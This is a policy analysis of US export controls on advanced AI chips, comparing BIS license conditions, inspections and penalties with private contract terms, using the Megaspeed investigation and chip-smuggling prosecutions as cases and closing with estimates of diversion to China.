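BIS has also acted on what it learned from a visit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$25000 penalty for export violations* (2024) describes a company that promised in a license application to make seal rings in the United Arab Emirates and sell them there. During a post-shipment verification, its director said the company had intended to export the rings to a company in Azerbaijan. BIS imposed a $25,000 penalty and suspended half of it.

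### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

The Super Micro case is the largest of the recent prosecutions. Willy Sun, the outside broker, pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023.

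The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. No court has ruled on the charges against Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, who denies them. The indictment came more than two years after the alleged scheme began.

Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company. They allege that the owner helped smuggle over $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

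These cases involve exporting without a license rather than breaking a license's conditions. They show that prosecutors can charge American sellers and brokers, but they don't yet show what would happen to a licensed buyer in Malaysia that broke its promises.

### Would a fine have stopped the sale?

Suppose that a server with eight H200s costs $300,000, so the 40 missing servers are worth $12 million, and that buyers in Shenzhen will pay 50 percent more. The data center makes $6 million by diverting them. If BIS treats the sale as one violation, the maximum civil penalty is:

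2 × $12 million = $24 million

The data center comes out behind, on average, if the chance of paying that penalty is higher than:

$6 million / $24 million = 25%

For any large sale, the break-even chance is half the profit margin regardless of the shipment's size, so with a 20 percent margin it would be only 10 percent.

BIS doesn't publish the chance of detection. As a rough guide, it carried out 1,786 post-shipment verifications in fiscal year 2025 and processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025:

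1,786 / 30,500 ≈ 5.9%

At that rate, the expected penalty is about $1.4 million, much less than the $6 million profit. The maximum penalty would have to be about $102 million, or 8.5 times the value of the servers, to cancel out the profit.

The true chance could be lower than 5.9 percent, since some checks cover goods that needed no license and officers can miss diversions. It could be higher, because a large order of AI servers attracts more attention than most exports, and employees and rivals can report a diversion. BIS may be able to charge several violations over the same servers, such as an unlicensed transfer and a false statement, which would raise the maximum penalty.

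A data center that is caught could also lose future business, on top of paying the fine. If that business were worth $78 million, the expected loss would about equal the profit even at 5.9 percent. A large cloud company could easily lose that much if it could no longer buy American chips. A data center with only 100 servers probably couldn't lose that much, and a shell company would lose almost nothing. Managers also risk prison, especially if their own country prosecutes this kind of fraud, as Singapore has.

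Raising the maximum fine would help less in the hardest cases than finding more diversions or making sure buyers have something to lose.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

If BIS puts the Johor company on the Entity List, its owners could set up a subsidiary with a different name and have it order the next servers. BIS has traditionally applied a listing only to the companies and addresses it names, so the agency would have to find the subsidiary and list it too.

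On September 30, 2025, BIS tried to fix this with the Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the restrictions would automatically apply to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. Their shares are added together, so a data center would be restricted if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent.

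Restrictions can also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a data center, the rule covers both. The listed company's share of the data center is only 25 percent, but the rule still applies because the holding company is itself restricted. An exporter would have to trace ownership at each level, which is difficult in countries where shareholder records aren't public.

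BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, less than six weeks after publishing it, as part of trade negotiations with China. It set the rule to return automatically a year later and estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer license applications during that year.

Just before the rule's suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), without first asking for public comments. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months from November 10, and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks.

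As of early December 2026, a listed company's subsidiary is not automatically restricted, but the rule could take effect in January, which leaves exporters only a few weeks to prepare.

The delay matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for most other goods. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company already needs a license for those chips because its ultimate parent is Chinese, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. But that rule doesn't apply if the listed parent is Malaysian, as in the Johor example. A new subsidiary could also buy less powerful computers and other equipment that don't need a license for Malaysia, unless BIS lists the subsidiary by name or the exporter knows of another reason the sale needs a license.

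## One buyer checked by both government and supplier: the Megaspeed case

US officials and Nvidia have both inspected Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that operates data centers in Malaysia. US authorities suspect that it helped move Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against it, and nobody had proved that it diverted any chips.

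### Timeline

Most of the official dates come from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on November 16, 2026. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarizes the statement.

- In 2023 Alice Huang founded Megaspeed. Nvidia gave it a coveted stamp of approval within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, as Bloomberg (2026) reported. It has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since then, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).
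- In 2024 Commerce started investigating Megaspeed after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).
- In the six weeks before May 15, 2025, Megaspeed completed most of its purchases, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by Crypto News Navigator.
- In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
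- In June 2025 US agents carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.
- On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its processors.
- On November 13 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into possible re-exports by Megaspeed and its local affiliate, SpeedMatrix.
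- On November 23 BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators a slightly different date for the end of sales, July 2025, according to Forlini (2026) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*.

### Whether the sales needed a license

Megaspeed probably didn't need a license for its chips. Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so ordinary buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no license until November 2026. Megaspeed's orders in the preceding weeks look like an attempt to beat the deadline, though an honest cloud company would have had the same reason to hurry.

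Megaspeed's purchases could still have needed a license for two reasons. The first is that BIS already required one for buyers anywhere in the world with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, which may have included Megaspeed. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, calling it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, according to *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), a press release from his office. BIS's Entity List rule also gives "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies. But a company that began as part of a Chinese group may no longer have a Chinese parent, so this doesn't settle the question.

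A seller would also have needed a license for China if it knew the chips were going on there, regardless of the address on the invoice.

If no license applied, Megaspeed was under no license condition to keep its servers in a particular building or admit American inspectors, though sending the chips to Shanghai without permission would still have been a violation. The case is therefore a poor test of license conditions, but it shows how much BIS can find out about a buyer without them.

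### What US officials inspected

BIS can require American companies to hand over export records, so Nvidia could not ignore the request of May 2025. BIS had less power to compel Megaspeed. American agents carried out the June check with local law enforcement officials, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They seem to have relied on the consent of Singapore's authorities and of the company, which says it cooperated with US inspections.

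Singapore had some reason to help. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) records that in April 2025 Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Singapore's police have also been investigating Megaspeed, but for suspected breaches of Singapore's own laws. The cooperation was evidently limited, since Singapore complained that the Americans had provided little help.

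The two departments have not published what the agents found. We don't know whether the agents counted any servers, compared serial numbers or asked who was renting the chips. The departments have described only the check in Singapore, while the servers that Nvidia's staff visited were in Malaysia. Officials may have gone to Malaysia as well, but they haven't said so.

The Justice Department's decision to lead a criminal investigation suggests that the visit did not clear Megaspeed. The agents did not necessarily find servers missing, because the department may have relied on shipping records or informants.

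BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List about 17 months after the check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any had occurred. The listing covers everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review license applications under a presumption of denial.

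BIS reportedly left out a provision that would have extended the Megaspeed listing to lower-end graphics cards, high-bandwidth memory and related hardware (Deutscher, 2026, *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*). The most advanced chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are made, but many weaker foreign-made products are not, so Megaspeed may still be able to buy those. The listing also does nothing about the processors Megaspeed already has.

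### What Nvidia's staff saw

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence for the claims of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the team look inside some of the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then halted shipments, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

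Nvidia may not have had a contractual right to open the boxes. Forlini explains that Nvidia typically sells chips to server makers rather than to companies like Megaspeed. The server makers build the chips into complete systems and sell those to data centers. A server maker's contract with Megaspeed or the terms of Nvidia's approval could have included a right to inspect, but Huang's public account doesn't mention one. As far as outsiders can tell, Nvidia's staff got in because Megaspeed wanted more chips.

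Nvidia's real power over Megaspeed was that it could stop supplying it, which it did 17 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. In December 2025, Megaspeed was still not on any American trade restriction list, and the government had not ordered Nvidia to stop selling to it, according to Crypto News Navigator. For more than a year, the main known barrier between Megaspeed and new Nvidia chips was Nvidia's own decision to stop selling.

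This is the best evidence in the case for private checks, but Nvidia did not act entirely on its own. It stopped selling about a month after Commerce asked for its records, and Huang said he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Most of the purchases came after he learned of it. The refusal to open the boxes may have been the immediate reason for the ban, as Huang says, but Nvidia would probably have looked less closely without the government's request.

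The finding of "no evidence" is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose 5 percent of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors, or 6,800, had gone to China. If the boxes that were supposed to hold them were the ones Megaspeed kept shut, Nvidia's team could have checked every installed server and found nothing wrong.

Megaspeed may also have had an innocent reason to keep the boxes shut. Opening a sealed server before installation can damage it or lead to a warranty dispute, and some of the equipment may have belonged to a customer. Megaspeed's refusal justified a pause in sales but didn't prove diversion.

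Nvidia's independence is in doubt because Megaspeed was its largest customer in the region, which gave it a commercial reason not to find a problem.

In a written statement to the House on December 1, Jensen Huang said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Two days later he told senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The statements are compatible because the second was about smuggling in general. He also argued that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. That argument is fair for a server that changes hands three times, but weaker for a customer that Nvidia had approved and whose data centers it could visit.

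### The Malaysian inquiry and the company's own count

Malaysia's trade ministry had earlier said there was no clear evidence of violations. In November 2026 it said it had never cleared Megaspeed or SpeedMatrix and was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

Malaysian officials have an advantage over American ones because they have legal authority in the country and control the customs records. But timing may be a problem for them, because Malaysia has required a permit to export high-end American AI chips only since July 2025, and Megaspeed had bought most of its processors by mid-May. If some left Malaysia in June, the exporter may not have needed that permit, although a false customs declaration could still be an offense.

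Megaspeed's own count could be the most complete of all the checks, because the owner can open every box, which neither Nvidia nor a visiting official could insist on. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the law firm will carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors and independently verify how it complies with export controls.

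But Megaspeed is paying for the count and can decide how much of the result to publish. The count will be convincing only if the lawyers get the serial numbers from the server makers rather than from Megaspeed, and if outsiders can check a sample afterward. The count also comes more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling, which would have been enough time to bring some servers back or replace them.

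### The congressional inquiry

Congress is now investigating how the government and Nvidia handled the case. The main complaint is that Commerce had concerns in 2024 but let Megaspeed keep buying. BIS could have put the company on the Entity List much earlier, or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

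Commerce could reply that investigators often wait before acting in public because a listing would alert a suspect, who could then hide servers and destroy records. This defense is reasonable for the first few months but less persuasive after June 2025, when agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's founder and the company knew it was under suspicion.

There is also an allegation of interference. *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Commerce investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that order. Senators will want to know whether the order slowed the investigation, though an agency can have ordinary reasons to coordinate its dealings with a large company.

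On December 1 two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. The Republicans who lead the committees suggested afterward that they were not satisfied, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator is demanding the letters in which Commerce told Nvidia about Megaspeed.

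At the Senate hearing, committee chair Tim Scott asked whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also told Nvidia to preserve its records. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

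Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told Commerce that it was ending sales, and Huang didn't know. This was the most useful question for judging private checks, because a supplier that finds a suspicious box can refuse the next order but can't search the premises or prosecute anyone. Its discovery is much less useful if it doesn't tell the government promptly.

### What each check could have detected

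| Check | What it could have shown | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's request for Nvidia's records | Which server makers bought the chips, and how many Nvidia expected Megaspeed to receive | Anything that happened after delivery |
| US check in Singapore | False or contradictory company records and answers | Servers missing from Malaysia |
| Nvidia's visits in Malaysia | Gaps among the installed servers, and reluctance to allow a full inspection | The contents of closed boxes, and anything moved after the visit |
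| Malaysian customs inquiry | Declared shipments out of Malaysia | Chips that left under a false description or never entered the country |
| Megaspeed's count | Every processor it has now | Where those processors were in 2025 |

These checks would be much more powerful if combined. An investigator could take the serial numbers from the server makers, remove those that match servers Megaspeed can show, and look for the rest in customs records. Nobody is known to have done this.

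Electricity use would offer a rough test without a visit. If all 136,000 processors were in H200 servers, with eight in each, the 17,000 servers would draw about 179 megawatts, at 95 servers per megawatt. Much lower electricity use would mean that many servers were switched off, still in boxes or somewhere else. Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's December 2025 reporting described such a gap, with imports far exceeding what usage data showed. But Huang's account of equipment awaiting installation could explain at least part of the gap.

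Journalists have found one piece of physical evidence in China through a loan filing. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao listed an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. The rack was at a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The filing included the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*.

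The number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, not to Megaspeed. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Server makers began delivering GB300 racks only in July 2025, around the time Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, so this rack may well have come through another buyer. Gigabyte's sales records should show who bought it first.

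Even a complete count would not show whether Megaspeed had rented its processors to companies in China, which was usually legal until November 2026.

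## Public conditions and private contract terms compared

Private controls are sometimes quicker than public ones. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. A fair comparison of the two should also include a strong contract, since many of the clauses that failed in earlier cases were little more than a promise not to resell.

Suppose the data center in Johor has grown and now buys directly from the Texan server maker. Its contract forbids resale without the seller's consent, lets the seller's staff visit at two days' notice, and requires software that reports where the chips are. The seller can end the contract as soon as the data center breaks it. BIS has also licensed the sale, on the condition that the data center admits US officials.

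The data center then sells 125 servers to a dealer across town. They hold 1,000 H200s and cost $37.5 million new. The dealer has never had a contract with the Texan company, and it sends the servers to Shenzhen.

### Who can enforce the promise

Under a rule called privity, a contract normally creates rights and duties only for the parties who made it. The Texan company can sue the data center for selling the servers, but it can't sue the dealer for breach of contract because the dealer wasn't a party to it.

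The exceptions mostly give outsiders rights. English and Singaporean statutes let an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, and American courts do much the same. The Texan company could therefore include a term letting the US government sue the data center. But two companies can't impose a contractual duty on a third without its consent. The Texan company might have a separate claim if the dealer knowingly persuaded the data center to break its contract, but it would have to prove what the dealer knew.

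BIS can charge the data center with an unauthorized in-country transfer and the dealer with an unlicensed reexport to China, even if the dealer never agreed to any restrictions.

Contracts have an underrated advantage in collecting money. A Malaysian court need not enforce a fine from BIS, but it will usually enforce an arbitration award, because Malaysia and more than 170 other countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958. If the contract sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore, the Texan company can win an award there and then seek to collect it from the data center's assets in Johor. A private seller may therefore find it easier than the US government to collect from a local company with no American business.

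A private contract term works only if the seller wants to use it. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that neoclouds and leading AI developers accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue in a single quarter. Most of the rest came from big cloud companies that are designing their own chips. Nvidia therefore has a good reason not to upset its neocloud customers.

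This incentive is weaker when chips are scarce, because a seller that drops one customer can find another. It would be much stronger in a slump, when the sales team might need the data center's next order to meet its target.

### What happens when the chips change hands

The seller can require the data center to include the same restrictions in any resale contract. But if any reseller leaves them out, they don't bind later buyers, and a data center already breaking its contract has no reason to include them.

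American patent law doesn't solve this problem. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product can't use the patent to enforce resale restrictions against later owners. The case was about printer cartridges, but the same reasoning applies to chips.

Software terms are more promising, because the chipmaker usually licenses software rather than selling it, so every new user has to accept the terms. But a license is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to break export law. Nvidia's license for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards has forbidden most data-center use since late 2017, yet the cards have still ended up in servers. Prosecutors allege that some of the servers in the $300 million case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, contained GeForce cards, according to *5G CATS* (2026),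 a technical proposal for preventing chip trafficking.

Public law is clearly better than private contracts at controlling resale, because the EAR bind the dealer in Johor even if it has no contract with the Texan company.

The best objection is that a duty which follows a chip doesn't reveal the chip's location. In the cases *5G CATS* describes, investigators worked out what had happened months or years later, from shipping and payment records. In one case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly been going on since October 2022. The law allowed prosecutors to bring charges, but by then chips could have been in use for nearly three years.

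### Who can look inside the building

The Texan company's engineers can visit the data center because its owner agreed to let them. They don't need the Malaysian government to approve the inspection, unlike BIS's officers, who often do. They also have the serial numbers and know what a working server looks like.

A supplier's inspection, however, may check for the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI computing, quotes press reporting on a broker who called himself William. He was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that case among those diverted to China.

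Software can monitor the chips between visits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, Nvidia told foreign neoclouds on November 30 to adopt Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses server data and communication delays to check whether the servers are in an authorized place.

In the Johor example, the dealer could wipe the software before shipping the servers. But 1,000 chips would then stop reporting at about the same time, and the Texan company could ask for an explanation that day. BIS might not send anyone for months, or at all.

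Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 processors at the time of the announcement, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly bought. The new requirement will raise that number, but it doesn't cover every kind of buyer. Customers may also distrust the tracking. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions and back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none. A seller that wants to track its chips must convince customers that it can't also read their data or switch off their machines.

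If a data center's operator refuses an inspection, neither the seller nor BIS can search the building; only the local authorities can. This helps explain why American officials put so much effort into working with other governments. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025).

### What a breach costs

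Courts normally award damages for breach of contract to compensate the victim, not to punish the other side. The Texan company has already received the full price of its servers. The dealer may have taken a sale from it, but the company couldn't lawfully have sold to the buyer in Shenzhen without a license. So it might win its case and receive very little.

A careful seller would instead write into the contract a fixed sum payable on breach. Whether the seller could collect it would depend on which law governs the contract. Since 2015, English courts have upheld such a sum if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. Singapore's highest court rejected this approach in 2020 and still asks whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely loss. A clause requiring the buyer to pay twice the price of the servers might therefore be enforceable under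 English law but not under Singapore law.

BIS can impose a penalty without showing that it lost anything. Its maximum civil penalty for the sale would be $75 million if it values the servers at what they cost new. A manager can also go to prison for an export violation, but not for breaching a contract.

Even the maximum penalty may not be enough to deter resale. Epoch AI lists one case in which servers originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. At the first markup, the sale would be a bad bet only if the data center faced a better than 50 percent chance of the maximum penalty, while at the second, a chance of about 14 percent would be enough. Shortages increase the temptation. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack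 of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026.

BIS may never collect its $75 million from a Malaysian company, but the seller might collect a smaller sum through arbitration. An honest business with plans to grow would probably fear losing its supply of chips more than either payment.

### How fast supply can stop

The Texan company can cancel the next delivery within hours of discovering the sale. It can also stop repairing the servers that remain in Johor and withhold spare parts and software updates. Chips already running would keep working but become harder to maintain.

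Buyers accept surprisingly harsh terms when supply is short. Summarizing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now wants to see a neocloud's customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. That right covers delays, not diversion, but Nvidia could presumably ask for a similar one against customers that resell. BIS asked for customer lists in its Data Center VEU program in 2024, and no data center is known to have completed that process.

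A seller can only stop its own sales, so the data center could turn to another manufacturer or to the secondhand market. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s went up for sale in the week after BIS's remote-access rule took effect. BIS can cover all suppliers at once with a temporary denial order, which it can issue in days, though it often waits much longer.

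A seller that stops deliveries also needs a legal excuse. If it cancels a large order on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, the customer can sue. A government order removes most of this risk, so sellers may move faster once BIS has acted. The events of November 2026 fit this pattern:

- On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to customers that weren't Chinese. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, notes that Nvidia hadn't imposed such a limit before.
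- On November 19, BIS's remote-access rule took effect.
- On November 26, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese firms.

The sellers went further than the law, which lets a data center provide Chinese customers with up to 757 H200s without a license. Refusing all Chinese customers is easier than counting chips and arguing about which data centers are linked. But it also shuts out a small Chinese company that wants ten chips for a lawful purpose, and that company can't appeal to anyone.

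### How long the duty lasts

Nvidia's 51 percent rule was a weak form of private control. It applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff reportedly passed it on by word of mouth. The company neither confirmed nor denied the rule when the story came out. Outsiders would have had no way to tell if Nvidia later dropped it.

Contract terms can outlast license conditions. If the United States stops requiring a license for chip exports to Malaysia next year, the conditions in the data center's license will lapse, but a five-year promise not to resell will remain in force. However, many contracts only require the buyer to obey "applicable export laws", and that obligation changes whenever the law does. The parties can also agree to drop a clause that has become inconvenient to both.

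Public duties have been unstable. BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks, and removed Korean chip plants from the VEU program without accusing them of a violation. Even Congress sometimes has trouble finding out which rules are in force. In August 2026, the chair of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to make clear that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule still applied (*Moolenaar*, 2026). That rule makes chip factories presume that certain advanced chips need a license unless there is good evidence otherwise.

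The decision to sell the H200 to China is the most important policy reversal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that it gave Chinese developers more computing power and created ambiguity and enforcement problems. If a contract had only required compliance with US law, its restrictions would have changed along with the policy.

A public rule also binds a supplier's competitors, which the supplier's own contract terms cannot do. If Nvidia alone refuses Chinese renters, its rivals can take the business, and Nvidia's shareholders will ask why it gave up the revenue. This may be why Nvidia used its November 30 announcement to support efforts in Congress to write the remote-access rules into statute.

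In the same announcement, Nvidia said it was applying those rules worldwide and would continue to verify shipments at customers' sites. The company didn't say whether "worldwide" includes American data centers. If it does, Nvidia's policy would cover some rentals that BIS's rule seems to miss.

Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and a national-security team under a new vice president. These changes could make its controls last longer, since someone will have the job of defending them against the sales staff. But Nvidia announced them the day before two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, and it was still looking at candidates for the compliance post. It is too early to know how much authority the compliance officer will have once congressional attention fades.

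### When the law dictates the clause

Governments can also order companies to include particular terms in their contracts. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the European Union's main regulation on trade sanctions against Russia, requires EU exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside the EU. The goods include aviation parts, firearms and the kinds of electronics found in Russian weapons.

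The EU adopted the measure on December 18, 2023, according to *EU Sanctions* (2024), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. From March 20, 2024, it applied to contracts made since December 19, 2023. Contracts with buyers in partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt, according to Thomson Reuters. For buyers elsewhere, the clause must include adequate remedies, such as termination and penalties.

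An exporter and its distributor can therefore be liable for different reasons. A German exporter that leaves out the clause violates EU sanctions, as the Dutch law firm Ploum warned its clients. If the exporter includes the clause and a Turkish distributor breaks it, the distributor is in breach of contract, and the exporter can use the contract's remedies. The exporter must also tell its national authority when it learns of the breach.

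The EU claims less power over goods abroad than the United States does, which is partly why it chose this method. EU sanctions generally don't bind a Turkish company doing business in Turkey, but a contract can. National Law Review describes the clause as greatly extending the reach of the EU's restrictions.

Article 12g requires the exporter's contract to include a promise not to re-export to Russia and a remedy for breach, but these still bind only the first buyer. Suppose the distributor sells to a company in Kazakhstan, which sends the goods to Russia. The Commission's suggested wording would make the distributor use its best efforts to prevent this, but the German exporter has no contract with the Kazakh company.

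The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) acknowledges that many exporters already used such clauses. It argues that a legal requirement makes negotiations more certain and deters buyers outside the EU. Both effects are plausible, since an exporter can now tell a reluctant customer that the law requires the clause.

No published study seems to have measured whether the clause reduced shipments to Russia. This would be hard to measure because a fall in trade after early 2024 could also have other causes. Four days after the EU adopted Article 12g, President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, which gave the same distributors another reason to stop. The EU was also strengthening its criminal penalties for sanctions violations, as the law firm CMS's *European Sanctions* describes.

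A similar American rule could still be useful for AI chips. It could require every exporter to include audit rights and location software in its contracts, even for sales that need no license. At present BIS relies more on guidance, in which it advises sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, whether it has a parent in China, and whether its line of business fits the order. But this guidance doesn't give sellers any rights against their customers.

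### Who should do the checking

Some researchers think that license conditions and contract terms are both inadequate without better technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on someone being able to verify how a chip is used after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep barred users off equivalent cloud services, but provide none of these abilities themselves. This is a little unfair to BIS, which carries out checks and now restricts large cloud rentals. But the paper is right that BIS's rules cover far more than it can check.

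C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, calls for BIS to coordinate with governments in the region, for meaningful checks on end users after the sale, and for companies to treat compliance as a continuing obligation. Its findings also show why a program aimed at neoclouds would miss some buyers. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts with little-known companies.

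American officials tend to emphasize new rules. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the November rule was meant to close off indirect access, and pointed to smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote rentals. Nvidia accepts that Congress and the administration should set limits, but argues that America needs cloud companies around the world to build on its technology. If the controls are too burdensome, some of those companies may buy from other suppliers, and then neither Nvidia nor BIS will have much influence over them.

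A seller can say that enforcement is the government's job, and the government can say that the seller should have known its customer. Both positions have some merit, but they let each side leave the checking to the other. A contract audit is most useful when the auditor has to report a missing server to BIS promptly. The public version of Nvidia's plan doesn't specify when Nvidia would report one.

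### How many chips reached China

The best estimates of diversion are very uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. An H200 counts as one H100 in these figures because the two do arithmetic at the same speed.

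Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling is discovered. Suppose allegations covering 150,000 H100 equivalents are true. If investigators and journalists find 80 percent of smuggling, the real total is about 190,000, but if they find only 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considered discovery rates across that range and judged about 25 percent most likely.

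The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, both still contested, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Most of the Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the 136,000 processors the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia cataloged at Megaspeed's sites. The list also includes about 15,600 chips from the Singapore fraud cases, although police there haven't said that those servers went to China. Epoch AI allows for such doubts in its model, but a few court decisions could change the estimate a lot.

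The second estimate starts from the Chinese black market, where selling these chips isn't illegal. It multiplies the number of sellers by how many chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

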